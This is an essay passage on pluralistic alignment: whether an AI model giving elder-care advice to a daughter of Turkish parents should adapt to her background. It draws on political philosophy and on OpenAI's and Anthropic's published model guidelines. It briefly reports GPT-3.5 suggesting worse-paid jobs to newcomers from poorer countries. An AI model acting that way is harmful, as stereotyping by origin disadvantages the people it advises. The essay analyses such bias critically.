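So far we've assumed that a model should fit the daughter's own views. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three other standards for handling disagreement over values, which they call forms of pluralism. An "Overton" model sets out the range of reasonable answers. A "steerable" model takes on a particular perspective when asked. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

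Matching a population's distribution of views suits a simulated survey but makes little sense for advice. The model would tell a random 55 per cent of women that their father should move in and the rest that he shouldn't. If the women's own views were split in the same proportions, the advice would match a woman's view in 0.55² + 0.45², or about 50 per cent, of cases. Always assuming the majority view would do better, matching 55 per cent.

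Presenting several reasonable views suits someone who hasn't made up her mind. The daughter could read about home nursing, a shared household and a care home, and what each would demand of her. But somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and that decision may have the same cultural slant as a single answer. A long list can also leave a tired person with all the work of choosing.

Steering comes closest to adapting to a background that a user has declared, but it matters what she has declared. If she writes that she wants to handle this the way her family in Turkey would, following those norms respects her wishes. If she only mentions where her parents came from, she has stated a fact about them and hasn't asked the model to follow their norms. The test of health advice by Varadarajan and colleagues goes further than steering because it rewards models for picking up norms that a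 user never stated.

On the individualist view, the model should answer the person and ignore group averages. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* supports part of this view, although its method trains models on group answers. It warns that such models could reinforce the belief that group membership determines a person's preferences.

A model can ignore group averages and still consider a person's background. If the father's memory gets worse, he may find it easier to speak Turkish than German, so a Turkish-speaking nurse could matter a great deal whatever the family's values. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) recommends that people who build simulations check whether a demographic attribute is legitimately relevant to the particular decision. The same check is useful for advice. It would let a model consider the father's first language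 when discussing nurses without relying on his birthplace to judge whether his daughter should give up her job.

### Profiling, dissent and neutrality

To adapt to migration status, an assistant has to record or infer it, and may then use it in harmful ways, as GPT-3.5 did when it suggested worse-paid jobs to newcomers from poorer countries. Some users also have good reason not to want a company to keep a note of their origins. The harm of a wrong guess depends on what the model does with it. If the model lists a Turkish-speaking nursing service that the daughter doesn't need, she can skip it in a few seconds, but if it leaves out care homes because Turkish families supposedly don't use them, she could spend years providing the care herself.

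Developers also can't rely on people's sense of what is realistic to catch such errors. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* reports that participants sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes and questioned unfamiliar ones. A model tuned to seem realistic might therefore become more stereotyped.

Adapting can also put pressure on people who disagree with their community. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that special rights for minority cultures can strengthen men's control over women, much of which takes place within the family. An assistant doesn't grant rights, but care for an ageing parent is the kind of case she had in mind, since daughters often provide it. If a model's advice to every daughter of Turkish parents is that a care home is a last resort, it adds to the pressure from relatives who already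 say so. This doesn't help a woman who disagrees with them, even if a survey shows that most of the community shares their view.

Defenders of adaptation reply that treating everyone alike isn't neutral. Will Kymlicka similarly argued in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that a government can't avoid favouring some cultures, because it has to choose school languages and public holidays. A model's default answer has the same problem, since it usually lies closer to Western opinion. Under a uniform default, the neighbour with German grandparents may get advice that fits without explaining anything, while the daughter has to describe her family first.

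This is a strong objection to the default, but it doesn't show that a model should guess the daughter's values from her background. The model could ask each woman who should look after her father. The neighbour might want her father to move in with her, and a model that asked only people with foreign parents would never find out. Kymlicka's position is also compatible with asking. He defends protecting minorities against pressure from the wider society, but he generally opposes letting a group restrict its own members' freedom.

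### What the developers say

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The April 2025 version classed many instructions as guidelines, which a model may set aside without an explicit request, based on "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history" (OpenAI, 2025). For instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, a user who mentions her Turkish parents could get different advice, even if she didn't ask for that.

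Another principle favours asking her. In a post about an earlier version, OpenAI said models should avoid steering users with an agenda, default to objectivity while exploring any perspective, and work to understand the user's goals and clarify assumptions. The two principles can conflict when the contextual cue is itself the assumption that needs clarifying. OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 18, 2026 update mainly concerns teenagers, false or unsupported premises, and honesty about what a model can do. The notes list no change on cultural background.

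Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company describes it as an explanation of its intentions and the reasons for them, and expects this to instil good values more reliably, but concedes that Claude's answers may not always live up to the document. This approach leaves much to the model's judgement in a case like the daughter's, so we can't predict from the constitution which reply she would get. To find out, researchers could send current models her message with and without the sentence about Turkey, and count how often the advice changes and how often the model asks what she wants.
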